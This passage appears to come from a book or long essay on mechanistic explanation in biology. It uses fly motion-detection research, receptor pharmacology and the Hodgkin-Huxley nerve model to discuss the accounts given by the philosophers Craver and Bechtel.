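The strong direction selectivity of T4 cells was a puzzle. One half of Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector distinguishes directions only weakly, and so does Barlow and Levick's detector, but T4 cells hardly respond to null-direction motion even before any subtraction has taken place.

Haag, Arenz and colleagues tested which operation T4 carries out by stimulating single columns with light (*Complementary mechanisms create direction selectivity in the fly*, 2016). They shone light through the fly's eye from inside the head, which made each column's viewing direction visible through a telescope, and aimed small spots of light along those directions. They chose T4 cells that prefer upward motion and stimulated neighbouring columns one after another with flashes of 472 milliseconds each. They compared the response with the sum of the responses to the same flashes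 given separately. If T4 enhances signals, an upward sequence should produce a response larger than this sum, and if it suppresses them, a downward sequence should produce a smaller one.

They found both effects, in different parts of the cell's field of view. At the lower end, which upward motion reaches first, responses to upward sequences were larger than the sum, and responses to downward sequences were no smaller than it. At the upper end, responses to downward sequences were smaller than the sum, and responses to upward sequences were no larger than it. Both effects appeared in the middle.

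Haag and colleagues then built a model with three inputs instead of two: a direct signal D from the centre, a delayed enhancing signal E from the side where preferred motion arrives, and a delayed suppressing signal S from the other side.

response = (1 + 5E) × (1 + 5D) / (1 + 10S)

Suppose each signal is either fully on (1) or off (0). During preferred motion the delayed E coincides with D, and the response is 6 × 6 / 1 = 36. During null motion the delayed S coincides with D, and the response is 1 × 6 / 11, or about 0.55. The table shows what happens if the model has only one of the two operations.

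| Version of the model | Preferred direction | Null direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement and suppression | 36 | 0.55 | 66 |
| Enhancement only | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| Suppression only | 6 | 0.55 | 11 |

When Haag and colleagues simulated moving stripes with more realistic signals, the contrast was even greater. With either operation alone, the response to null motion was almost as large as the response to preferred motion. After the subtraction, however, the three versions behaved much alike. An insect's turning and its tangential cells' responses both come after the subtraction, which explains why half a century of experiments on them had not settled the question. To choose between the models, biologists had to stimulate single columns and record from T4.

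Haag and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that cells preferring opposite directions sharpen each other's responses by mutual inhibition. They blocked the output of all T4 and T5 cells with a toxin and found the cells just as selective as before, so the selectivity must arise in each cell's own input branches, its *dendrite*.

### The wiring and the membrane

If enhancement and suppression occur at opposite ends of T4's field of view, the cells responsible should connect to opposite ends of its dendrite. Haag and colleagues made this prediction in 2016. Shinomiya and colleagues (2019), in *Comparisons between the ON- and OFF-edge motion pathways in the Drosophila brain*, confirmed it with an electron microscope. They imaged a block of optic lobe less than a fifth of a millimetre long, at a resolution of 8 nanometres, and traced every type of cell that connects to T4 and T5. With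 the timing that other groups had measured and the chemical signal each cell releases, the map gives this picture of T4:

| Position on the dendrite | Main input cells | Timing | Effect on T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where preferred motion arrives | Mi9 | Slow | Inhibits in the dark, stops in the light |
| Centre | Mi1, Tm3 | Fast | Excite |
| Where null motion arrives | Mi4, C3, CT1 | Partly slow | Inhibit |

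The map also showed that T4 cells receive input from at least seven types of cell and from other T4 cells, whereas the 1956 model has only two inputs and the 2016 model three. Borst and colleagues could not say what each input is for.

Suppression is easy to understand in such a cell, because an inhibitory signal that arrives with an excitatory one cancels much of it. Multiplication is harder to explain. In *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* (2018), Borst proposed that T4 multiplies its inputs when an inhibition is removed. Mi9 is active in darkness and keeps chloride channels open in T4's membrane. While they are open, excitatory current leaks away through them and changes the voltage little. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction silences Mi9 first, which closes the channels. When excitation arrives from Mi1 and Tm3 a moment later,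 the same current produces a larger change in voltage.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested the proposal by recording the voltage of T4 and its main input cells in living flies. In their model, T4's voltage is an average of the voltages towards which its channels drive it, weighted by how far each type of channel is open (its conductance). The excitatory channels drive the cell towards −21 millivolts, the chloride channels that Mi9 controls towards −71, and the cell's permanent leak towards −65. The next table uses these values and an invented conductance of 0.5 for each type of channel when open.

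| Mi9 | Excitation | Voltage of T4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Off | −68 mV | 0 |
| Silent | Off | −65 mV | +3 |
| Active | On | −52.3 mV | +15.7 |
| Silent | On | −43 mV | +25 |

The two effects add up to 18.7 millivolts when they occur separately, but together they produce 25 millivolts. The combined effect only resembles multiplication, and channels that open and close are enough to produce it.

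The account predicts that T4's electrical resistance should rise just before its voltage does, and only when a bright edge moves in the preferred direction. Groschner and colleagues measured this rise, which peaked at about 147 per cent of the starting value. When they used a genetic method to remove most of the chloride channel, GluClα, from T4, the resistance stayed high instead of peaking, and the cells became less selective. Normal cells gave 73 per cent of their best response to an edge moving 60 degrees away from the preferred direction, while the altered cells gave 90 per cent. Flies without the channel in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to bright edges, though not dark ones, and could no longer keep a dark bar in front of them.

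In 2019 Borst and colleagues had listed a similar finding, slightly stronger turning without the channel, as evidence against the proposal, because a cell that has lost its enhancement should respond less. Groschner and colleagues attribute the result to the permanently high resistance, which leaves T4 too excitable by motion in every direction. This explanation fits their recordings, but their model omits about 15 per cent of T4's inputs, and it cannot simply be extended to T5, where the corresponding input excites the cell. Researchers still don't know how T5 enhances its signals. Two groups that recorded T4's voltage in 2018 saw no enhancement in the voltage and suggested that it arises later, when voltage controls calcium entry. The 2023 review *Visual processing in the fly, from photoreceptors to behavior* still says that direction selectivity "may involve" a combination of enhancement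 and suppression.

Later work has also corrected the picture of four neat directions. *Populations of local direction–selective cells encode global motion patterns generated by self-motion* (2022) reports recordings from 3,537 T4 and T5 units in 14 flies, whose preferred directions cluster around the axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* (2025) reconstructs 350 T4 cells from images of a whole fly brain and estimates each cell's preferred direction from its shape. The directions vary across the field of view, largely because of how the lenses of the eye are arranged. Hassenstein and Reichardt had to infer a mechanism from responses, but now that the mechanism is known, anatomists can predict a cell's response from its structure.

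### Langley's rooster

Pharmacologists started with a simpler stimulus-response relation, in which the stimulus is a drug and the response is what a muscle or gland does. In the 1850s the French physiologist Claude Bernard studied curare, a South American arrow poison. *Minding the gap*, a history of chemical transmission between nerves, reports that after a dose of curare, an animal's muscle no longer contracted when Bernard stimulated the nerve, but it did when he applied the current directly to the muscle. The poison therefore had to act somewhere around the junction between nerve and muscle.

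In 1905 John Newport Langley, a physiologist at Cambridge, used an anaesthetised rooster to narrow down where nicotine and curare act. Nicotine made the bird's legs stiffen, and curare relaxed them again. Either drug might have acted on the nerve endings, so Langley cut the nerves, let them degenerate and tried again. The drugs still had their effects, which meant they acted on the muscle. But an electric current still made the relaxed muscle contract, so they could not be acting on the contractile machinery. According to *A binding question*, a history of the receptor concept, Langley concluded that the muscle must contain another component, which receives the stimulus and passes it on to the contractile material. He called it the *receptive substance*. *Discovery of the First Neurotransmitter Receptor* quotes him as writing that what combines with the two drugs "is not identical with the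 substance which contracts".

Langley's evidence was better than a response curve, because he had intervened on the nerve and on the muscle separately. But he knew the receptive substance only by what it did, and nobody could isolate it. In the 1920s the pharmacologist Alfred Joseph Clark measured how frog muscle responded to acetylcholine, the chemical that nerves release onto muscle. The response roughly followed the Hill equation with n = 1, as it would if each molecule combined with one receptor. This supported Langley, but work on the toad's rods later showed that other mechanisms can produce the same curve. Henry Dale, a leading pharmacologist of the time, remained doubtful about receptors.

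### Ahlquist's two orders

Adrenaline, a hormone of the adrenal glands, narrows some blood vessels and widens others, and it can make a uterus contract or relax. Many physiologists thought that the body must have one receptor, or one chemical messenger, for excitation and another for inhibition.

In 1948 the American pharmacologist Raymond Ahlquist compared the potencies of adrenaline and several close chemical relatives in different organs. Three of these drugs are enough to show what he found.

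| Order of potency, strongest first | Responses |
|---|---|
| Adrenaline, noradrenaline, isoprenaline | Blood vessels narrow, pupil widens, uterus contracts |
| Isoprenaline, adrenaline, noradrenaline | Blood vessels widen, uterus relaxes, heart beats harder |

One organ may need ten times as much of every drug as another, because it has fewer receptors or because less of the drug reaches it. Such differences shift all the potencies together and leave their order unchanged, much as losses of light in the eye shifted Hecht's curves sideways without changing their shape. If every organ had the same receptor, the order should therefore be the same in all of them. Ahlquist found two orders and inferred two types of receptor, which he named alpha and beta. These types did not match the old division into excitation and inhibition, because the drugs had the same order of potency for strengthening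 the heartbeat as for relaxing the uterus.

The inference assumes that each drug acts on the receptor itself, which can be wrong. Textbooks describe phenylephrine, a common decongestant, as acting directly on alpha receptors. But *The Pharmacological Effects of Phenylephrine are Indirect, Mediated by Noradrenaline Release* presents the case that it works by releasing noradrenaline, which then acts on the receptors. If so, its potency in an organ would depend on both the receptor and how much noradrenaline there is to release.

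Ahlquist's scheme was useful long before anyone had seen a receptor. It explained Dale's 1906 observation that adrenaline lowered an animal's blood pressure, instead of raising it, after a dose of ergot extract. Ergot blocks the alpha receptors, so adrenaline acts only on the beta receptors, which widen blood vessels. In the early 1960s James Black, a Scottish pharmacologist, reasoned that a drug that blocked beta receptors would reduce the strain on the hearts of patients with angina. His search led to propranolol, one of the most widely used heart drugs of the following decades. As late as 1973, Ahlquist wrote that to him receptors were an abstract concept for explaining how tissues respond to chemicals.

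### From potency to protein

By then biochemists had begun to isolate Langley's receptive substance. In 1970 Jean-Pierre Changeux, who had helped to devise the concerted model of haemoglobin, and his colleagues identified the acetylcholine receptor in the electric organ of an eel, which contains far more of it than muscle does. They used a snake toxin that binds very tightly to the receptor. The receptor consists of five protein subunits around a central channel. When acetylcholine or nicotine binds, the channel opens and lets charged particles into the muscle cell, which leads to contraction. Curare occupies the same binding sites without opening the channel.

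Langley had extended his idea to other drugs, including atropine, which widens the pupil. The receptor that atropine blocks also responds to acetylcholine, but neither it nor Ahlquist's receptors contain a channel. These receptive substances play the same role as those with a channel but work by a different mechanism. They belong to the family of G protein-coupled receptors, which pass a signal to a second protein inside the cell. According to *G Protein-Coupled Receptors* (2024), this family has more than 800 members and includes the targets of about 30 per cent of all drugs approved in the United States.

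A purified protein that binds adrenaline might be only part of the receptor, or something else. In 1983 Robert Lefkowitz's group in North Carolina tested this by putting purified beta receptors into the red blood cells of a frog, which normally lack them. The cells then responded to adrenaline-like drugs, and the drugs' order of potency matched the one Ahlquist had found for beta receptors. Three years later Lefkowitz's group and collaborators at the drug company Merck cloned the gene for one beta receptor. The sequence showed that the receptor is a chain that crosses the cell membrane seven times and, to general surprise, resembles rhodopsin, the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells.

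Cloning also showed how much pharmacologists had been able to learn from potency alone. By the 1980s they had split the alpha and beta receptors into subtypes, again from differences in how drugs acted on them. *α1-Adrenergic Receptors in Neurotransmission, Synaptic Plasticity, and Cognition* reports that certain drugs bound 10 to 100 times more tightly to one subtype, alpha-1A, than to another, alpha-1B, and that the cloned genes confirmed the distinction. Cloning then revealed a third subtype, alpha-1D, which pharmacologists had not recognised. Ahlquist's two receptors are now divided into nine, in three families.

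None of this explained how a drug on the outside of a cell affects a protein on the inside. In 2007 Brian Kobilka, Raymond Stevens and their colleagues published the structure of a human beta receptor, worked out from how its crystals scatter X-rays. A second structure followed in 2011, with the receptor activated and joined to its G protein. The drug sits in a pocket near the outer surface. Comparing the two structures shows that when the receptor is activated, the inner end of one of the seven segments swings outward by 1.4 nanometres and makes room for the G protein. This movement is how the receptor passes on the stimulus, a step that Langley had inferred but could not describe.

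### A molecule and a circuit

Lefkowitz's group had a clean test because the beta receptor still worked when it was moved from one cell to another. T4 cells cannot be tested this way, because a T4 cell in a dish would not detect motion. Its selectivity depends on which cells connect to which end of its dendrite, and on which points in space those cells respond to. Fly researchers therefore had to silence cells in place, and they needed a wiring map as well as a list of parts.

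In both cases researchers knew what to look for from the old stimulus-response work. Ahlquist's order of potencies was the evidence that the purified protein was a beta receptor. Fly researchers recognised T4 and T5 because these cells distinguish directions of motion and the cells before them in the pathway do not. They would probably not have looked for a delay, a multiplication or a subtraction without the 1956 model.

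The models were most reliable about what the system computes or distinguishes, and least reliable about how many parts it has. The fly does compare neighbouring points at different times and subtract the signals for opposite directions, and alpha and beta receptors do exist. But like Moore's experimenter, the biologists had found only the minimum number of parts. The fly's motion detector turned out to have at least seven inputs rather than two, and there are nine receptors rather than two.

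A part of a model may also have no single, separate counterpart in the animal. In the fly, the delay comes from differences in speed among several types of cell, and the multiplication happens in T4's membrane when one set of channels closes just before another opens.

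## What does Craver require of a mechanistic explanation?

Fly researchers had a model that accurately predicted an insect's turning, yet they spent half a century looking for the cells that produced it. Craver has tried to work out what such a search is for and when it has succeeded. He began in a paper with fellow philosophers Peter Machamer and Lindley Darden, and set out his full account in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). His main test case is the nerve impulse. Physiologists had an excellent mathematical model of it in 1952, but Craver argues that they could not fully explain it until they discovered the proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

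### Entities and activities

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from one condition to another. They call the starting point the *set-up conditions* and the end point the *termination conditions*. Entities are things such as molecules and cells, and activities are what they do. Scientists usually name activities with verbs such as *bind*, *open*, *repel* and *diffuse*.

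One of their examples is the start of a nerve impulse. The inside of a resting nerve cell is about 70 millivolts more negative than the outside, and it contains much less sodium. The membrane contains sodium channels, proteins with a pore that stays closed at rest. When a rise in voltage spreads from a neighbouring stretch of membrane, it repels the positive charges on a coiled segment of each channel. The segment turns and the pore opens. Charges on the pore's lining let sodium through and keep most other ions out. Sodium flows in because there is less of it inside and because the negative interior attracts it, which raises the voltage further.

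The set-up conditions here include the shape and position of the channel, the difference in sodium, the temperature and the acidity. Machamer and colleagues avoid calling these "inputs" because they are already present, and most are parts of the mechanism rather than things fed into it. "Output" would be just as misleading, because nothing comes out when sodium enters.

Some philosophers would describe the same events as a series of objects with changing properties: channel closed, channel open, voltage higher. Machamer and colleagues think this leaves out how each state brings about the next. They write that, strictly speaking, what penicillin does cures pneumonia, rather than penicillin itself. In a diagram of the form A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and the explanation has a gap if nobody knows which activity an arrow stands for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,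 critics complain that this approach doesn't explain well enough what an activity is. Craver partly answers them in later work by requiring activities to pass the test of intervention.

Organisation matters as much as the parts. Potassium channels also open during an impulse, but later than sodium channels. They let potassium out, which brings the voltage back down. If both types opened at the same moment, the two currents would largely cancel and there would be no impulse.

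### Gaps and wrong answers

Machamer and colleagues reproduce two early diagrams of how cells make proteins, and the diagrams failed in different ways. One, drawn by the biochemist Paul Zamecnik in 1953, showed where the energy comes from and where in the cell proteins are made. But it was a mechanism sketch, because it lacked a step that puts the amino acids in the right order to make a particular protein.

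A year later James Watson adapted an idea from the physicist George Gamow and proposed that RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, has holes whose shapes depend on the bases around them. In his proposal, each type of amino acid fits a hole of a particular shape, and neighbouring amino acids then bond into a chain. This account did include a step that orders the amino acids, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in ribosomes, and this RNA is very similar across species whose DNA differs greatly, so its holes could hardly have put amino acids into so many different orders. Biologists later found that another type of RNA carries a copy of the order from DNA, and that small carrier molecules, each bringing one amino acid, attach to it by hydrogen bonds.

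Watson's proposal was a *how-possibly* account. It described parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon, and it made protein synthesis intelligible even though it was false. A *how-actually* account describes the parts and activities that do produce the phenomenon. In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), Craver accepts only how-actually accounts as adequate explanations. He notes that people can multiply with two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most people don't multiply that way.

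Craver uses *filler terms* to mean words that can hide gaps in an explanation. His examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent". These terms are harmful when people forget that nobody knows the details, but not when biologists can supply them, as they can for "coding" in DNA. Neuroscientists disparagingly call colleagues "boxologists" if their diagrams consist of boxes with such labels.

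An ideally complete description is the opposite extreme from a sketch. It includes every entity, activity and feature of organisation that is relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver doesn't recommend writing one, because it would be too unwieldy for making predictions and no human could follow it. As with cystic fibrosis, the purpose of an answer determines how much detail it needs, but not which details are relevant. Some critics take the ideal to mean that more detail always makes a better explanation. Craver and David Kaplan reply that only relevant details add anything, as Hochstein reports in *Mechanistic Mayhem*.

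Craver gives a practical reason for insisting on the actual parts even if a model without them predicts equally well. Someone who knows the mechanism can work out what would happen if conditions changed, including in ways nobody has tried. He illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli, who gave seven chimpanzees a clear tube with a peanut inside and a trap in the floor to one side of the peanut. Three of them learned to insert a stick at the end farther from the peanut, which pushed it away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and harmless, they still inserted the stick at that end. They had learned a rule that worked but did not seem to understand why.

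### The equations of 1952

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, two Cambridge physiologists, studied the giant axon of the squid, a nerve fibre up to a millimetre thick. They used a device called a voltage clamp, which holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. From these measurements they built an equation for the total current I through a patch of membrane:

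I = C × dV/dt + gK × n⁴ × (V − VK) + gNa × m³h × (V − VNa) + gL × (V − VL)

The first term is the current that charges the membrane, where C is the membrane's capacity to store charge and V is the voltage. The other terms are the currents of potassium, sodium and a small leak of other ions. Each is, by Ohm's law, a conductance (how easily the ion crosses) multiplied by the voltage driving the ion. VK, for example, is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to move in either direction. The constant gK is the membrane's highest possible conductance for potassium, and n, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of that conductance is available at any moment. For sodium, m and h determine how much is available.

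If n is 0.5, for instance, the potassium conductance is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, of its maximum. The maximum for the squid is about 36 millisiemens per square centimetre, so the conductance is about 2.25. At a membrane voltage of zero, with VK at −77 millivolts, the outward potassium current is 2.25 × 77, or about 173 microamperes per square centimetre.

The fourth power comes from the timing of the current. When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage suddenly, the potassium conductance increased only after a delay, but when they lowered it again, the conductance began to fall at once. They let n follow a simple rule:

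dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here α and β are rates that depend on the voltage. At a fixed voltage, n moves smoothly towards a new value without delay. Raising n to the fourth power delays the rise but not the fall, as the table shows for an n that rises from 0 to 1 and later returns to 0 with the same time constant.

| Time after the change, in time constants | n while rising | n⁴ while rising | n⁴ while falling |
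|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | almost 0 |

Hodgkin and Huxley then worked out what an axon would do without the clamp. Their equations reproduced the shape of the impulse, the threshold for starting one and the period afterwards when the axon is hard to excite. They also predicted the impulse's speed, which Huxley found by trying different values and solving the equations step by step on a hand-cranked calculator. If the value was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity. It returned to its resting value only for a speed of 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed was 21.2. The agreement is remarkable because the formulas for sodium and potassium came from clamped axons, in which no impulse travels.

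### Did the equations explain the impulse?

Craver argues that the equations alone did not explain the action potential, and he can cite Hodgkin and Huxley in support. They warned that the equations' success was not evidence for any particular mechanism of the conductance changes, and that very different equations would probably have worked as well. They had suggested that potassium might cross the membrane where four particles were all in the right position, each with probability n, which would make the conductance proportional to n⁴. For sodium, three particles would have to be in position and a fourth, blocking particle absent. But they had chosen these powers for convenience, and they acknowledged that a fifth or sixth power would have fitted potassium slightly better. In 1960 Kenneth Cole and John Moore needed a 25th power to fit the longer delay that follows a strongly negative voltage,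 but nobody took this as evidence that the membrane contained 25 particles.

Craver therefore regards the particles as a how-possibly account, and the equations for n, m and h as a phenomenal model of how the conductances change. He quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who notes that a lookup table of conductances would have served just as well. An equation alone also cannot show what causes what, as the example of the flagpole and its shadow showed.

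The philosopher Marcel Weber argued in 2005 that the Hodgkin and Huxley model is explanatory because it applies laws of physics and chemistry to the conditions in the axon. Craver acknowledges in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* that the model is a near-ideal example for anyone who thinks that explaining something means deriving it from laws. But Ohm's law gives the current only once the conductance is known, and no law in the model explains why the conductance changes when it does.

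Levy objects in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that Craver's case depends on reading only part of what Hodgkin and Huxley wrote. He points to their next sentence, which Weber had also noticed, where they call fairly simple changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that their equations fit. Levy thinks they left out molecular detail deliberately, to show how the behaviour of a whole cell arises from many small events.

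Suppose, for example, that a patch of membrane has 10,000 potassium channels, each with four gates that open and close at random, and that each gate is open half the time. On average, 625 channels, or one in sixteen, have all four gates open. The number typically varies by only about 24 in either direction, so the conductance of the patch is fairly steady even though each channel is unpredictable. You can understand why the conductance is steady without knowing what the gates are made of.

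Kenneth Schaffner, another philosopher of biology, defended the model in 2008 for a different reason. He sees theories in biology as collections of typical examples that researchers extend to other organisms by analogy, and he considers the squid axon one such example. The model also works for many other nerve cells if researchers change its constants and currents. Craver accepts that the equations apply widely, but he does not think that fitting more cases turns a description into an explanation.

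Much of this dispute disappears once we separate the question of why the voltage rises and then falls from the question of why the membrane lets sodium in and then stops. Hodgkin and Huxley could answer the first question. Sodium rushes in and potassium then flows out, and they could show that currents of the measured size were enough. They did not know the answer to the second. Craver concedes most of this, granting that the equations, together with what physiologists already knew about ions, gave a partial explanation. Levy is less convincing when he says that Hodgkin and Huxley left out the second answer deliberately. They had first tried a mechanism in which carriers ferry ions across the membrane, and when it did not fit, they settled for what Hodgkin later called a "more pedestrian aim". But Levy is right that leaving out detail can be a merit, because physiologists who know the channels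 well still choose to use the equations.

### What the channels added

For years after 1952, "channel" was itself a filler term. In the 1960s, the physiologists Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that sodium and potassium ions pass through separate protein pores with gates that open and shut. Hille recalls that prominent scientists at Biophysical Society meetings would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first that it had no mechanistic implications.

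Such doubts faded as several independent methods detected the channels. Physiologists recorded currents through single channels, biochemists purified and sequenced the proteins, and others altered them one amino acid at a time. Craver treats such agreement as one mark of a real part, and another is that researchers can use the part to change something else. Hodgkin and Huxley's particles never met these criteria, although the guess about potassium was partly right. Levy notes that the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens, but no particles move across the membrane in the way Hodgkin and Huxley imagined.

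Knowing about the channels also let physiologists answer questions that they could not answer from the equations. In 1973 Armstrong and his colleagues put a protein-cutting enzyme inside squid axons. The sodium channels still opened when the voltage rose, but they no longer shut off afterwards. The 1952 equations can describe this result by fixing h at 1, but nobody could have used them to predict that an enzyme would cause it, or that the enzyme would work only from the inside. The enzyme works, and only from the inside, because the part that shuts the channel off is a piece of protein on the channel's inner side.

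Another example is a tiny current that accompanies the opening of sodium channels. It comes from the movement of the channel's own charges and plays no role in carrying the impulse. Craver nonetheless thinks that an explanation of how the channel senses voltage must account for it, because such by-products help rule out mechanisms that would otherwise fit equally well.

### Which parts belong?

A nerve cell contains many parts that don't contribute to the impulse. To say which parts belong to a mechanism, Craver needs an account of constitutive relevance, the relation between a phenomenon and the working parts that make it up. His account of levels depends on the same relation. A sodium channel's opening is at a lower level than the impulse because it is one of the impulse's working parts. The impulse may itself be a working part of something larger, such as a worm backing away when someone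 touches its head.

Levels in this sense relate a mechanism to its parts, rather than sorting everything in the world by size. There is no answer to whether a T4 cell in a fly is at a higher level than a haemoglobin molecule in a person, because neither is part of a mechanism that contains the other. Mechanisms are also always mechanisms of something that happens, as Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021) point out in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, so a worm as such does not have one. They add that we can identify the parts of a stopped clock only by thinking of the clock as running.

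They also deny that a whole can cause changes in its parts, or that the parts can cause changes in the whole. The rise in voltage causes the fall that follows it, but it doesn't cause the impulse, because the rise is the first part of the impulse. The philosopher David Lewis similarly pointed out that saying a sentence does not cause you to say its first half.

If the relation between part and whole is not causal, how can an experiment reveal it? Craver's answer is *mutual manipulability*. Zednik, in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, quotes his informal version, in which one can "wiggle" the whole by wiggling the part and wiggle the part by wiggling the whole. More exactly, three conditions are together enough to show that a component belongs to the mechanism of a phenomenon:

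1. The component is a part of the system that shows the phenomenon.
2. Some change to what the component does changes the phenomenon.
3. Some change to the phenomenon changes what the component does.

Fly researchers had met both experimental conditions for T4 cells by silencing them and recording from them during motion. The next table applies the test to a nerve impulse.

| Part of the cell | Does changing it change the impulse? | Does making the axon fire change it? | Belongs? |
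|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium channels | Yes: pufferfish poison blocks them and stops the impulse | Yes: they open | Yes |
| Vesicles at the end of the axon | No: botulinum toxin stops them releasing their contents, but the axon still fires | Yes: they release their contents | No |
| DNA in the nucleus | No: an axon cut off from the nucleus still fires for hours | No, during a single impulse | No |

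The vesicles, small sacs of the chemical that carries the signal to the next cell, fail the test because they only respond to the impulse. DNA would pass the second condition if the question were how an axon keeps working for months, since the cell needs its genes to replace worn-out channels. Craver therefore restricts the test to the conditions that matter for the question. In 1961 Hodgkin and two colleagues squeezed most of the contents out of a squid axon and refilled it with a salt solution. The axon still conducted impulses, which eliminated many candidates at once.

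The third condition excludes parts that are merely necessary for the phenomenon. For example, stopping a person's heart will prevent them from reading a word aloud, but starting to read hardly affects the heart.

A part can fail the test and still be relevant, because Craver offers the three conditions only as sufficient for relevance. For example, if a spare part takes over when an experimenter removes a component, the phenomenon may not change, even though the component normally contributes to it.

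### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Craver took his idea of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward, who developed it for his account of causation. An *ideal intervention* on one variable changes a second variable, if at all, only through the first. For example, a doctor testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure must not also make the patients rest, because rest alone might lower it.

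Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued in 2016 that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to see what happens to its parts. A physiologist who makes an axon fire also makes its sodium channels open, and the opening is part of the firing rather than a later effect of it. Similarly, a teacher cannot raise a class's average mark without raising at least one pupil's mark. Romero (2015) made a closely related point in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls interventions on a whole "fat-handed", meaning that they change more than one relevant variable at once.

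If they are right, no ideal intervention can meet Craver's third condition. And if an ideal intervention on the whole could change the part, Woodward's theory would imply that the whole causes changes in the part, which Craver denies.

Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini proposed an alternative in 2017. Researchers who change a phenomenon always find that they have changed some of its components too. Baumgartner and Casini infer that these components constitute the phenomenon, because that best explains why nobody can separate the two. Şerban and Holm, in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, call this the "No De-Coupling" account.

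Craver, Glennan and Povich reply by looking again at what experimenters do. To study how a worm backs away from a touch, a researcher taps its head, which is the input to the response, and records from a neuron. In a second experiment, she stimulates or silences the neuron and watches whether the worm moves backwards, which is the output. She never intervenes on the response as a whole. Each experiment therefore tests an ordinary causal claim, in which the cause does not contain its effect.

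They also require the two experiments to match. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire weakly, but only a much stronger burst, which a tap never produces, makes the worm move backwards. Each experiment would show an effect, yet the neuron would not help turn taps into backward movement. So the activity the researcher produces in the second experiment should be like the activity the tap produces in the first. A component that passes both tests lies on a causal path from input to output, and Craver and his co-authors conclude that constitutive relevance simply is this *causal betweenness*.

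The reply answers the charge of incoherence. Physiologists who block sodium channels or record from them are not attempting the impossible, and the new account describes their experiments better than the old one did. But it gives up more of the original idea than its proponents admit. They say that it keeps the spirit of mutual manipulability, but Baumgartner and Casini deny this in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. They describe the original account as meant to explain constitution as a relation other than causation and to separate the parts that belong to a mechanism from those that do not. Under the new account, experimenters find the parts by establishing causes, and "mutual" no longer fits because nobody manipulates the whole.

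It also remains difficult to separate the parts that belong to a mechanism from those that do not. Many human nerve fibres have a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulator that makes impulses travel much faster. When disease strips the sheath away, impulses slow or fail, and speech may become slurred. Most physiologists would include myelin in the mechanism of speaking. Yet reading a word aloud does not noticeably change the myelin, so it does not lie between input and output as a sodium channel does. Craver and his co-authors can answer that their experiments are only a sufficient test and that other evidence may show a part to be relevant. This answer defends the test, but not the claim that relevance is the same thing as causal betweenness. Machamer and colleagues would count the myelin among the set-up conditions because it is already in place when the impulse arrives. They would then need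 another reason to leave out the heart, which is also in place and just as necessary.

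## How does Bechtel say mechanisms are discovered?

Craver's conditions help to judge an explanation that has already been proposed. Bechtel has been more interested in how biologists arrive at a proposal, and in why their first proposals so often go wrong in the same way. *Discovering Complexity* (1993), which he wrote with the philosopher Robert Richardson, studies cases from biochemistry, genetics and neuroscience and describes two rules of thumb that biologists use. *Decomposition* means dividing a system into parts, or its capacity into simpler operations. *Localisation* means assigning one of these operations to a particular part. Both rules depend on a guess about how the system is built, and researchers usually have to act on the guess to find out whether it was right.

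### Parts and operations

Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. In the heart, for example, the chambers contract and the valves stop blood from flowing backwards. No chamber or valve circulates blood by itself, and together they do so only if they act in the right order. Machamer and colleagues spoke of "activities", but Bechtel and Abrahamsen prefer "operations" because the word draws attention to the thing operated on, such as the molecule that an enzyme changes.

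In a *functional decomposition*, researchers start from what the whole system does and look for simpler operations that would together produce it. A biochemist can list the reactions that turn sugar into alcohol, and the substance each one produces, without knowing which enzymes catalyze them.

A *structural decomposition* starts from the parts. In 1952, for example, the cell biologist George Palade used an electron microscope to show that the mitochondrion, a small compartment in the cell, has an inner membrane with many folds. Other microscopists later found tiny knobs on the folds. Microscopists described the folds and knobs several years before anyone understood what they were for.

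To explain a system, researchers need to divide it into *working parts*, which carry out the operations in the functional decomposition. Most ways of dividing a system are useless for this. Craver points out that you could dice anything into cubes, but the cubes wouldn't do anything that helps explain the whole. One field usually identifies the parts and another the operations, and matching them up can take decades. Biologists did this for respiration, the process by which cells get energy from food, in the middle of the twentieth century. They found that cells begin to break down sugar in the fluid outside the mitochondria, continue in the mitochondria's interior, and finish on their folded membrane.

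Successfully matching a part to an operation is evidence for both. In 1949 Palade and his colleague Albert Claude argued that the Golgi apparatus, which microscopists had been drawing since the nineteenth century, did not exist in living cells. They could produce something that looked just like it from materials similar to the stains used to prepare cells. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi area, where the cell packages them for export. Once the structure had a known function, he and other serious investigators stopped doubting that it was real.

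### Simon's rooms

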